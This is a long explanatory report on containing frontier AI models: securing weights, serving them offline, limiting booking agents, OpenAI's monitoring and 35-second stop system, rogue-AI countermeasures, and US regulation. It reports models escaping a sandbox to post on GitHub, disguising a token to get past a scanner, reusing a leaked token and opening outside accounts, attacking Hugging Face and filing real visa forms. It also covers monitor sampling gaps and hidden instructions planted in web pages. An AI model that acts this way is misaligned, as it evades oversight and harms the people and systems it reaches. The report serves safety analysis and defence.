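Anthropic's scheme keeps the protected part small. A simple program called a loader decrypts the data, passes it to the AI chip and returns encrypted results. Most of the other inference software runs outside the protected region, where engineers can change it often. Anthropic intends the weights to stay protected as long as the loader works correctly, whatever the rest of the system does. Because the loader is short, it is also much easier to check than a whole inference system.

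The key server then becomes an obvious target, because it controls which machines are trusted. An attacker who took it over could approve their own machine and use it to decrypt a stolen copy of the weights. Anthropic is exploring arrangements in which outside parties check the code and run their own key servers. If a machine needed approval from two such servers, an attacker would have to break into both.

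Speed seems to be a smaller obstacle than it once was. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) ran models inside the protected mode of NVIDIA's H100 chip, with messages encrypted all the way from the user, and found that the added delay was negligible for a model as large as Qwen-32B (about 32 billion parameters). A frontier model is spread over many chips that would also have to encrypt what they send each other, so the delay could be longer.

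#### What current chips lack

In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND noted that the versions for AI chips didn't protect against physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues found the same gap in March 2026 when they compared commercial chips with SL5's requirements.

One shortcoming of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips is that they depend on the host's main processor for protection. A paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, describes two approaches, in which either the AI chip protects its own memory or the main processor extends its protected region to cover the chip. SL5 requires the first, because otherwise an attacker who breaks the main processor's protection would also get the weights.

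Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to block the host computer's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there, and to restore access only after encrypting the results. The chip also has to detect tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data, and it might respond by erasing that data.

The chip should run only firmware (its built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed. This keeps intruders from replacing the firmware, but a state that stole the manufacturer's signing key could write firmware that switches off the other protections.

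Developers also use several kinds of chip. The blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that Google's did not yet support confidential computing. A thief can target the least protected chip that holds the weights. A developer could keep its most sensitive model on the best-protected chips, but would then have fewer machines to serve it.

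#### What developers say they use

In June 2025, Anthropic said it was in the early stages of work on a system based on its scheme. Because hardware support was incomplete, it would rely on its computing providers to guard the data centres and to secure the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Someone inside a provider could therefore still steal the weights. Anthropic may later add bandwidth limits to the servers that hold decrypted weights, or have the loader run a request only after a safety classifier has signed it.

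Developers' published safety frameworks are a poor guide to what they have built. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for treating risks was 21%. This category covers safeguards against misuse as well as measures to stop theft and self-copying, so it doesn't measure weight security alone. The paper also cautions that a company's practice could be better or worse than its written commitments. A customer or regulator checking whether a service uses secure processors should ask for the attestation records.

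Secure processors can also hide customers' messages from the developer. In *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, perfectforward sees this as an advantage for both developers and customers, because a thief would have to break the same protections to get the weights as to read the messages. But a developer that can't read messages can't check them for misuse. To detect misuse while keeping messages private, it would have to run its filters inside the protected region and let out only a warning or a refusal. Investigators would then have much less evidence after an incident.

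### Four ways to serve a model

A developer can also decide who gets to use the model and where its copies are.

| Way of serving | Where the weights are | Main routes to theft | What the developer can see and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Data centres of the developer and its cloud providers | The internet, staff and suppliers | Can monitor requests, block accounts and withdraw the model |
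| Vetted customers only | The same, on fewer servers | The same, but fewer people can reach the service | The same, and it knows who each customer is |
| Copy on a customer's premises | The customer's building as well | The customer's network and staff, and physical access to the machines | Little, unless the customer shares its records |
| Copy in an air-gapped government network | A secure government site as well | Insiders, carried media and lapses in the site's isolation | Only what the government reports |

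Restricting a service to vetted customers keeps most attackers away from the gateway. It also reduces how much text the service sends out, so the developer can set a lower cap on output. But a spy can still get in through a customer's account, and may find it easier to steal a login from an approved company than to apply for one.

A copy of the model on a customer's premises is within reach of people the developer didn't hire. The developer can encrypt the model before sending it, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes. A key service releases the key only after the customer's hardware and software have passed attestation, and the customer can then run the model but can't read the weights. This should stop a curious administrator, but it is less reliable against a determined thief, who may be able to attack the chips physically. If the installation has no outside connection, the key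 service has to be on the customer's site too, which gives the thief another target.

#### o3 at Los Alamos

The best-documented copy of a model on a government network is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another o-series model on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported on 28 August that Venado was running o3. The machine had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories also use it, and its uses include studying how plutonium ages.

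The model runs on Venado's own chips, so a copy of the weights must be on the machine. Los Alamos describes the network as classified but doesn't say whether it is air-gapped, how the weights got there, or what stops its staff from copying them. Outsiders therefore can't judge how safe the copy is. It may well be safer than OpenAI's own copies, since nuclear laboratories already have the guards, vetted staff and separate networks that AI companies are only beginning to plan.

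OpenAI also risked less than if it had delivered its best model, because it released the stronger GPT-5 that same month. Giving offline customers an older model is a reasonable way to limit the damage from a theft, but those customers get weaker answers, and a stolen older model can still be dangerous.

#### Whose secrets the air gap protects

Governments have their own reasons for wanting offline copies. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, argues for air-gapped AI in national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. It warns that a cloud provider can see every question its customers ask, and cites Samsung, whose source code leaked through ChatGPT. It also raises concerns about malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, hidden biases that might influence decisions, and laws on where data may be stored.

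An air gap deals well with the first of these concerns because the questions never leave the building. It also limits what hidden instructions can do, since a model that follows them can't send secrets outside. It doesn't remove a bias the model learned in training, because that bias is in the weights.

Viggh and Tsagaratos argue from the point of view of a customer with secrets to protect. For the developer, however, each offline copy of the model removes only the connection to that customer and adds a place from which a thief can take the weights. The developer's own service is still online, so the weights are no safer than before.

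The added risk grows with the number of copies. If each site had a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and the sites were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^20 ≈ 33%.

The 2% figure is invented, and a nuclear laboratory is surely safer than an average company. But a thief needs only one copy of the weights, and RAND warns that an extra, less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive protection. At SL3, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each new copy, and that no more than 20 people be allowed to make one.

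RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak needed a sophisticated attack, because both developers had already given copies to outsiders. Meta had sent its model to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

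### Imitation from answers

A rival that can't steal the weights can still train its own model on the deployed model's answers. This is called distillation, and developers also use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets SL5 has to protect, partly because rivals could use them this way.

Network isolation can't prevent distillation from a public service, because the imitator receives only what any customer would. The amount of data is also small. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, which is 0.1% of a day's output for a service that sends out a trillion tokens a day.

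RAND recommends monitoring for unusual numbers and patterns of questions. The monitoring should cover each user's activity across many sessions and all users together, because an imitator may use many fake accounts. The service can then suspend suspicious accounts or refuse to answer their questions. This should catch a careless imitator, but a patient one can spread its questions over months and thousands of accounts until they look like ordinary use.

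The developer can also make each answer less useful for training. Some services return the model's probability for each possible next word, and an imitator can learn much more from these probabilities than from the chosen word alone. A service can omit them or, as RAND suggests, add small random errors to them. Withholding the model's written reasoning also helps, since a rival learns more from a worked solution than from a result. Each measure makes the service less useful to honest customers, who use the reasoning, for instance, to check the answer.

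A rival gains less by imitating a model than by stealing its weights. An imitator needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, and the copy learns mainly the skills covered by the imitator's questions. A thief gets every ability at once, including dangerous ones that the public service blocks.

Offline copies make imitation harder to detect. The customer can ask its copy any number of questions without the developer seeing them. A contract can forbid using the answers to train another model, but the developer would have trouble detecting a breach. This matters little if the customer is a nuclear laboratory, but a good deal more if it is a company that builds AI products.

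### Published weights

None of these measures applies once a developer has published a model's weights, and RAND observes that securing particular copies then no longer has any value. The developer can release a better version or take down the download page, but it can't recall the copies that people already have. It therefore has to test whether a model is too dangerous to publish before it releases the weights.

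Publishing a model's weights removes the conflict between the developer and a customer that wants to work offline. A defence ministry can run an open model on an air-gapped network, where its questions stay private, and the developer doesn't have to protect that copy. If an open model is good enough for the job, this is the simplest offline arrangement.

The ministry may still need to protect the model's weights if it trains the model further on its own data, because the new weights can contain what the model learned from that data. SecurityWeek gives the example of a model that detects financial fraud. A criminal who stole its weights could study how it recognises fraud and learn to avoid detection. An organisation that adapts an open model this way should protect the new weights as carefully as the data it used.

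## Restricting, stopping and recalling agents that are online

An agent that books travel has to work on airlines' websites, so containing it now has to mean limiting what it does on other people's computers rather than keeping it inside the developer's network.

Restrictions are harder to check when an agent is meant to be online. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring could treat a query to an outside chatbot as a breach because the training run was supposed to be offline. A booking agent contacts outside machines all day, so monitoring software has to distinguish permitted requests from forbidden ones, and both may go to the same airline.

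### Six measures applied to a booking agent

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel for under £600. The agent has a browser and can use the customer's card, email and passport details. It might misread the calendar and book the wrong week. A fake hotel page might contain hidden instructions to send the passport details to a stranger. If the flight is full, the agent might exploit a flaw in the airline's website to take someone else's seat. In a similar case, Claude Mythos Preview broke into a university's server after a research tool on the university's website returned an error.

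| Measure | Booking the wrong week | Sending passport details to a fake hotel | Breaking into the airline's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | No help, unless the price exceeds the spending limit | Helps only if the agent doesn't hold the details | No help |
| Short-lived credentials | No help | No help with the details; limits later use of a stolen login | Limits how long the agent can use a login it has misused |
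| Limited destinations | No help | Prevents it if the fake site isn't on the list | No help, since the airline has to be on the list |
| Human approval | Prevents it if the customer reads the dates | Prevents it if sending the details needs approval and the customer is suspicious | Little help, since the agent may not ask |
| Monitoring | Little help, since the booking looks normal | May detect it, probably too late | May detect it in time |
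| Automatic stop | No help, since nothing triggers it | Prevents further leaks | Ends the break-in but doesn't repair the damage |

An agent should have only the permissions its task requires. The customer may have £5,000 in the bank and ten years of email, but the agent needs only a virtual card with a £600 limit and the messages that confirm its bookings. The bank enforces the card's limit, so it holds even if a web page has tricked the agent. But the customer can only restrict access to their own accounts, and an agent could exploit a flaw in the airline's website without any permission from them.

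Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give software access to an account. If a token expires after an hour, a thief who finds it the next day can't use it. But an agent that acts every two seconds could take 1,800 actions in that hour. Keeping credentials away from the agent altogether is safer. For example, a separate program can hold a customer's card number and enter it only on a payment page that the customer has approved. That program should also renew expired credentials, because an agent that can renew its own can keep its access indefinitely.

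An allowlist for a booking agent might contain a few hundred airlines, hotel chains and booking sites. It would exclude a family guesthouse that takes bookings on its own website. As a compromise, the developer could let the agent read any page but fill in forms only on listed sites. This leaves a small leak because an agent can encode text in the web addresses it requests, as OpenAI's agents did to pass notes to each other.

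Human approval works best for the few steps that are hard to undo. An agent might click 60 times to make a booking, and a customer who had to approve every click would soon stop reading the requests. A single request just before payment is more useful, as long as the dates, price and seller come directly from the payment page. If the agent writes these details itself, it may describe the booking it planned instead of the one it is about to make.

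Monitoring can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's monitoring system as of late October. In frontier reinforcement learning and in staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent, a reviewing model checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards running these checks at least every 30 minutes. Other activity first goes through a quick automatic screen, and the reviewing model then examines whatever the screen flags, plus a random 5% of the rest.

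If the screen misses some kind of misbehaviour completely, the chance that the random sample includes at least one of *n* cases is

1 − 0.95^n.

The chance that the sample includes at least one case is 5% if there is a single case and about 90% if there are 45. The sample is therefore likely to reveal repeated behaviour, provided the reviewing model recognises it, but it does little to protect the first customer affected.

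Checks every 30 minutes would also be too slow for a booking agent, which may finish in five minutes. After a late alert, the customer might still be able to cancel the flight, but couldn't take back passport details the agent had already shared. Any step that can't be undone needs a check before it happens, even if this makes every booking a little slower.

### How quickly an agent can be stopped

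OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that can stop any research job that uses a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works. Each job gets an identification number when it starts and must include it in every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. After an order to stop, Control Room refuses permission and the model stops producing output for that job.

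The order takes up to 35 seconds to work because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking every time. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs, which matters because there are many of them and they change often.

The 35 seconds are only the last part of the delay:

total time = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop.

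In the September run, OpenAI took up to 15 minutes to detect the problem and more than two hours to act on it. If the alert had triggered Control Room directly, the whole response would have taken under 16 minutes. At one action every two seconds, the agent could still have taken more than 400 actions in that time, nearly all of them before the alert, so with that change in place, faster detection would help more than a faster stop.

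Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a more encouraging test, in which OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident and its new monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. However, OpenAI had studied this incident closely while improving the system, so a new kind of attack might take longer to detect.

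Cutting off the model doesn't necessarily end everything the agent started. The underlying research process may keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Similarly, a booking agent might have written a program that checks fares every minute and buys a ticket when the price drops. That program doesn't need the model, so it would keep buying tickets. A complete stop also has to end such programs, cancel the agent's credentials and disconnect its machine. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped a job and how many of those stops were false alarms.

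Control Room covers research, while OpenAI has separate systems for taking down models that serve the public. The rule that everything stops when the control system fails would be harder to apply to a public service, because a false stop would interrupt every customer, whereas in research it wastes some computing time. It could also stop an agent partway through a task, such as after it has booked a customer's flight but before it has booked the hotel. The service should therefore keep a list of each agent's completed actions outside the agent's control, so that a person can finish or cancel the booking.

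### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's account of 18 November 2026 describes three stages in its handling of a frontier model, each with different main safeguards. The table is based on the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Classifiers are programs that recognise and block dangerous requests or actions.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
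| Research | Isolated training and testing environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' real work, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Tasks for customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI isolates models during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It calls the move to internal deployment a major change in risk and relies more heavily on alignment from then on.

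The case for this change rests largely on tests run between the two stages. Some look for specific failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of staff's work with Codex to see how the new model would behave. OpenAI also normally requires employees who use Codex to run Auto-Review, a tool that assesses risky-looking actions and refers them back to the user. During internal deployment, OpenAI monitors particularly for agents that copy data out or send confidential information to unapproved destinations.

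How safe this arrangement is depends on how well the tests predict what a model will do in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives mixed evidence. Models that scored better in one set of tests tended to behave better in real use, so the tests help developers compare models. But models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. A failure rate measured in tests may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate among customers. In this case the tests made the models look less safe than they were, but a developer can't count on the error going in that direction.

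Once a model is public, OpenAI also looks for misuse that has already happened. Its agents and staff can compare activity across many accounts. The company gives only vetted users access to its models' strongest abilities in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's September training guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover either kind of deployment. Other developers therefore have less guidance to copy at these later stages.

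### What models have done with permitted access

Tests had already missed serious problems in a model that OpenAI's staff were using. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model, which was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

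In one case, an AI agent was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The agent spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and posted its work on GitHub.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner recognised a login token in the model's code and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces that its program rejoined when it ran. It wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Approving actions one at a time works badly against such behaviour because each step can look harmless.

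OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed what happened. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity.

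That judgement looks generous for at least two of the missed cases, which did little harm only because the model's attempts failed. In one, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. In the other, it ran a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That report covers a short period and only what the monitors could see. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to escape and are getting better at it. The blogger fears that OpenAI will keep patching individual failures without dealing with their cause. The memory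 training does address one cause, since the model had been losing track of its instructions. But losing track of instructions doesn't explain the disguised token, because the model knew that it was evading a control.

In a hacking test that began on 25 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents had to break into three simulated networks. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. This rate is much higher than the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's review of its own tests, but the institute also counted less serious actions and had switched off safeguards against hacking.

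According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19, and another developer's models for the rest. In one, Sol found a GitHub token that the other developer's agent had left in public, and used it to investigate whether a machine in the test was checking GitHub for updates. It also registered accounts with outside network service providers. In the other, Sol exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The attack didn't work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

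The institute had told the agents which networks they could attack but not what they could do on the internet, which it considers a possible cause. Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but other measures would have been more dependable. If the token had expired, Sol couldn't have reused it. If the institute had allowed downloads only from listed sites and blocked new registrations, Sol couldn't have opened the accounts.

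Monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began. The institute stopped the runs and contained the activity within about an hour, but an agent that acts every few seconds can do a lot in three days.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the scope it had been given. OpenAI also says in its November account that it held the model back. A model that often exceeds its instructions is particularly unsuited to work on the web, where permissions and allowlists can't cover every possible action.

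Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove the danger if staff still use it. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about whether to release their next models and whether to train more. Some feared that the models' abilities were growing faster than the means of controlling them. Portfolio cautions that many of the claims about unreleased models come from anonymous people and that the report has no measurements to support them. But Anthropic's spokesperson said on the record that using a model only internally doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security.

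### What a developer can take back

A developer that finds a problem after release can cut off access quickly, but it has much less control over what has already left its systems.

| What is outside | What the developer can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's account | Block it | The customer may open another |
| Keys and tokens the developer issued | Cancel them | Data already copied, and credentials from other companies |
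| A model on the developer's servers | Take it offline or switch customers to an older version | Programs that agents have already started |
| Actions already taken | Ask the people affected to reverse them | Payments, messages and published files that nobody can reverse |
| A copy on a customer's premises | Refuse to renew its key, if it needs one; otherwise ask the customer to delete it | An offline copy may keep running |
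| Published weights | Remove the download page | Every copy that people have made |

The submission to GitHub shows how quickly an action becomes permanent. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Several record-breaking entries then built on it, and Claude Opus 4.7 used it when another company tested that model on the same contest. The leak was harmless and perhaps useful, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to recall a leaked password or piece of attack code.

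Cancelling the developer's own keys wouldn't close Sol's accounts with outside companies, so somebody has to ask each company to close them. That requires a record of every account the agent opened. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and the same rule makes sense for deployed agents. Staff who stop an agent should also save a copy of its machine before wiping it, because the machine may hold the only evidence of what else needs reversing.

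Taking down a hosted model stops all the agents that depend on it, including those doing useful work. A developer will hesitate less if it has an older version ready and has practised switching to it. Customers can also prepare by making sure nothing urgent depends on a single model.

### If a model ran outside anyone's control

All these recall methods work only if someone still controls the machines running the model. If a model copied its weights to other computers, its developer could no longer stop it by closing accounts or refusing requests. No model did this in the 2026 incidents described here.

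Governments would first need to know who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants needed reliable attribution to decide how to respond internationally. Attribution could take days even in a simple case, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face.

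If investigators could locate the copies, they could ask the owners of the host computers to shut them down, disconnect a network or cut the power to a data centre. This might well be enough at an early stage, because a frontier model needs many specialised chips, which few places have. A smaller or compressed model could run in more places and would be harder to find.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He examines three responses that might have global reach and that the United States might attempt alone at short notice.

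The most destructive is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. This would create an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. At its peak, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, but a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold. Data centres might therefore survive while power grids failed. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

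15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The nuclear detonations would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war and strike back. People would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI. Vermeer doubts this is viable, and it is hard to imagine a government being confident enough to try it.

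Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but nobody has a single switch for it. Vermeer considers three ways:

- The largest network operators could all withdraw the routing information that tells other networks how to reach them. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but many of these operators are outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
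- The 12 organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system could switch them off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead.
- Governments could disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private links and connections within countries would remain.

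Shutting down the internet would harm hospitals, banks, power companies and everyone else who depends on it. The shutdown would only slow the AI's spread, because copies already running would stay where they were. People would then have to find and delete those copies while coordinating without the internet.

The remaining option is to release other software against the rogue AI. One kind would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the AI needs, while another would find and delete copies of the AI. This would be more precise than a pulse or a shutdown, but Vermeer regards it as speculative. Such programs might fail against a sophisticated AI or get out of control themselves.

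He calls his analysis preliminary, and concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably once an AI has spread around the world. He therefore mainly emphasises preventing that spread and planning internationally before a crisis. Planning for the local measures would be much cheaper than preparing for any of the global ones. Governments could keep a current list of the data centres able to run a frontier model, with a contact at each who has the authority to cut its power at any hour.

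## Who can require isolation, and the case for and against

Developers chose most of their 2026 isolation measures voluntarily, including OpenAI's decision to train frontier models offline, and can reverse them. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI requires a developer to disconnect a training site. Other documents contain promises or advice about containment, but a company can ignore them without breaking the law.

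### What binds a developer today

| Instrument | Status | Isolation and outgoing data | Reporting of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Requires adequate cybersecurity but names no method | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Promise by the companies that sign, which helps them show that they comply with the Act | Covers theft of weights and models that copy themselves out, but requires no air gap | Within five days for a serious security breach |
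| California's SB 53 | Duty | Only what the developer's own framework promises | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duty from 1 January 2027 | Relies on the developer's framework, as in California | Within 72 hours |
| White House accord | Promise | Models must not access outside systems in unintended ways | To a committee of the company's own board |
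| Federal practices of October 2026 | Guidance | Allowlists and a monitored gateway | Recommended |
| Super Intelligence Force | Demand, with no new rule behind it | None | Immediately |

SB 53 can make a company's safety promises legally binding. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* explains that the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework ruled out internet access during frontier training, California could fine the developer for connecting a training run to the internet. A developer that leaves isolation out of its framework avoids this risk, so the law gives companies a reason to promise little.

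The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking this part of the law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework that commits it to rating each new model's risk in four categories, including loss of control, and the rating determines the safeguards. The group says OpenAI published no such ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) also reports the accusation. OpenAI denies breaking the law and says it assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project says the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the category that matters most for containment.

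California's SB 53 didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. The law's definitions probably explain the gap. As passed in 2025, it requires developers to report stolen weights or a loss of control if either causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Agents can take over dozens of servers without meeting either condition. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

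At the federal level, the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Donald Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, comes closest to a promise of containment. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies' promise that their models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in training or in deployment. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are supposed to check the controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, though its text states that it may make sense to write these steps into law later. The auditor assesses whether the controls work as the company intended, so a company with weak controls could still pass.

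The October guidance is more specific. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises ten voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA for organisations that train or test agents. These include strict allowlists, a monitored gateway for network traffic, and ways to terminate agents quickly. A site that followed this advice would have restricted network access but would not be air-gapped. The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, which is a good reason to air-gap the site instead wherever the work allows it.

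The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions counts as instructed, so its actions fall outside the definition. If lawmakers copied this definition, they would need another category for an agent that breaks into a bank because of instructions hidden in a web page.

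The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials, wants developers to report incidents immediately. Its first case involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the practice copy failed to load and the model used the real form on a State Department website instead. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, but the department processed none of them. An offline test would have ended with an error message because the model could not have reached the real form.

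Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders is building a system for developers to report breaches and other problems. The first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

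### Using older laws

California is also testing whether laws that don't mention AI already require containment. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office calls the July attack foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". Bonta had already claimed in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that developers are legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks during testing as well as after release.

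The fines would matter little. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations, but a court order could matter more than the money. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices. A judge could order OpenAI to keep hacking tests offline and let an inspector check compliance. The order would bind only OpenAI, though other developers would probably take note.

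OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The incidents in Anthropic's tests support this, but they also strengthen the case for a rule that covers everyone.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also been investigating OpenAI and other developers, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it might be able to act against a company that falsely told customers its tests were isolated. But an investigation alone doesn't require isolation.

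### Options for a rule

Lawmakers who want to require isolation have to decide what triggers the requirement. It could be the computing power used to train a model, the model's tested abilities, the type of work or a harmful result.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) favours computing power as the basis for regulation because regulators can apply it before training starts, whereas developers often discover a model's abilities only afterwards. He describes a threshold of 10^26 calculations as an emerging standard. Auditors could receive anonymised usage reports from large data centres and send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that responds late may be in use for an undeclared run. Inspectors could also visit to check that nobody has tampered with the chips.

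A threshold based on computing power becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If better methods kept halving the computing needed every eight months or so, the past pace that RAND cited, then after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with only

10^26 / 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

calculations, and the rule would not apply. Belfield expects regulators to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems, which would exempt even more of these models.

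A rule based on a model's tested abilities would track the danger more closely. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US agencies define hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. Isolation could become mandatory above a certain level. The examiners would have to repeat the tests during training, since a model can cross a threshold before training ends. They would also need to isolate the model before its first test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so requiring isolation only after the results would have been too late.

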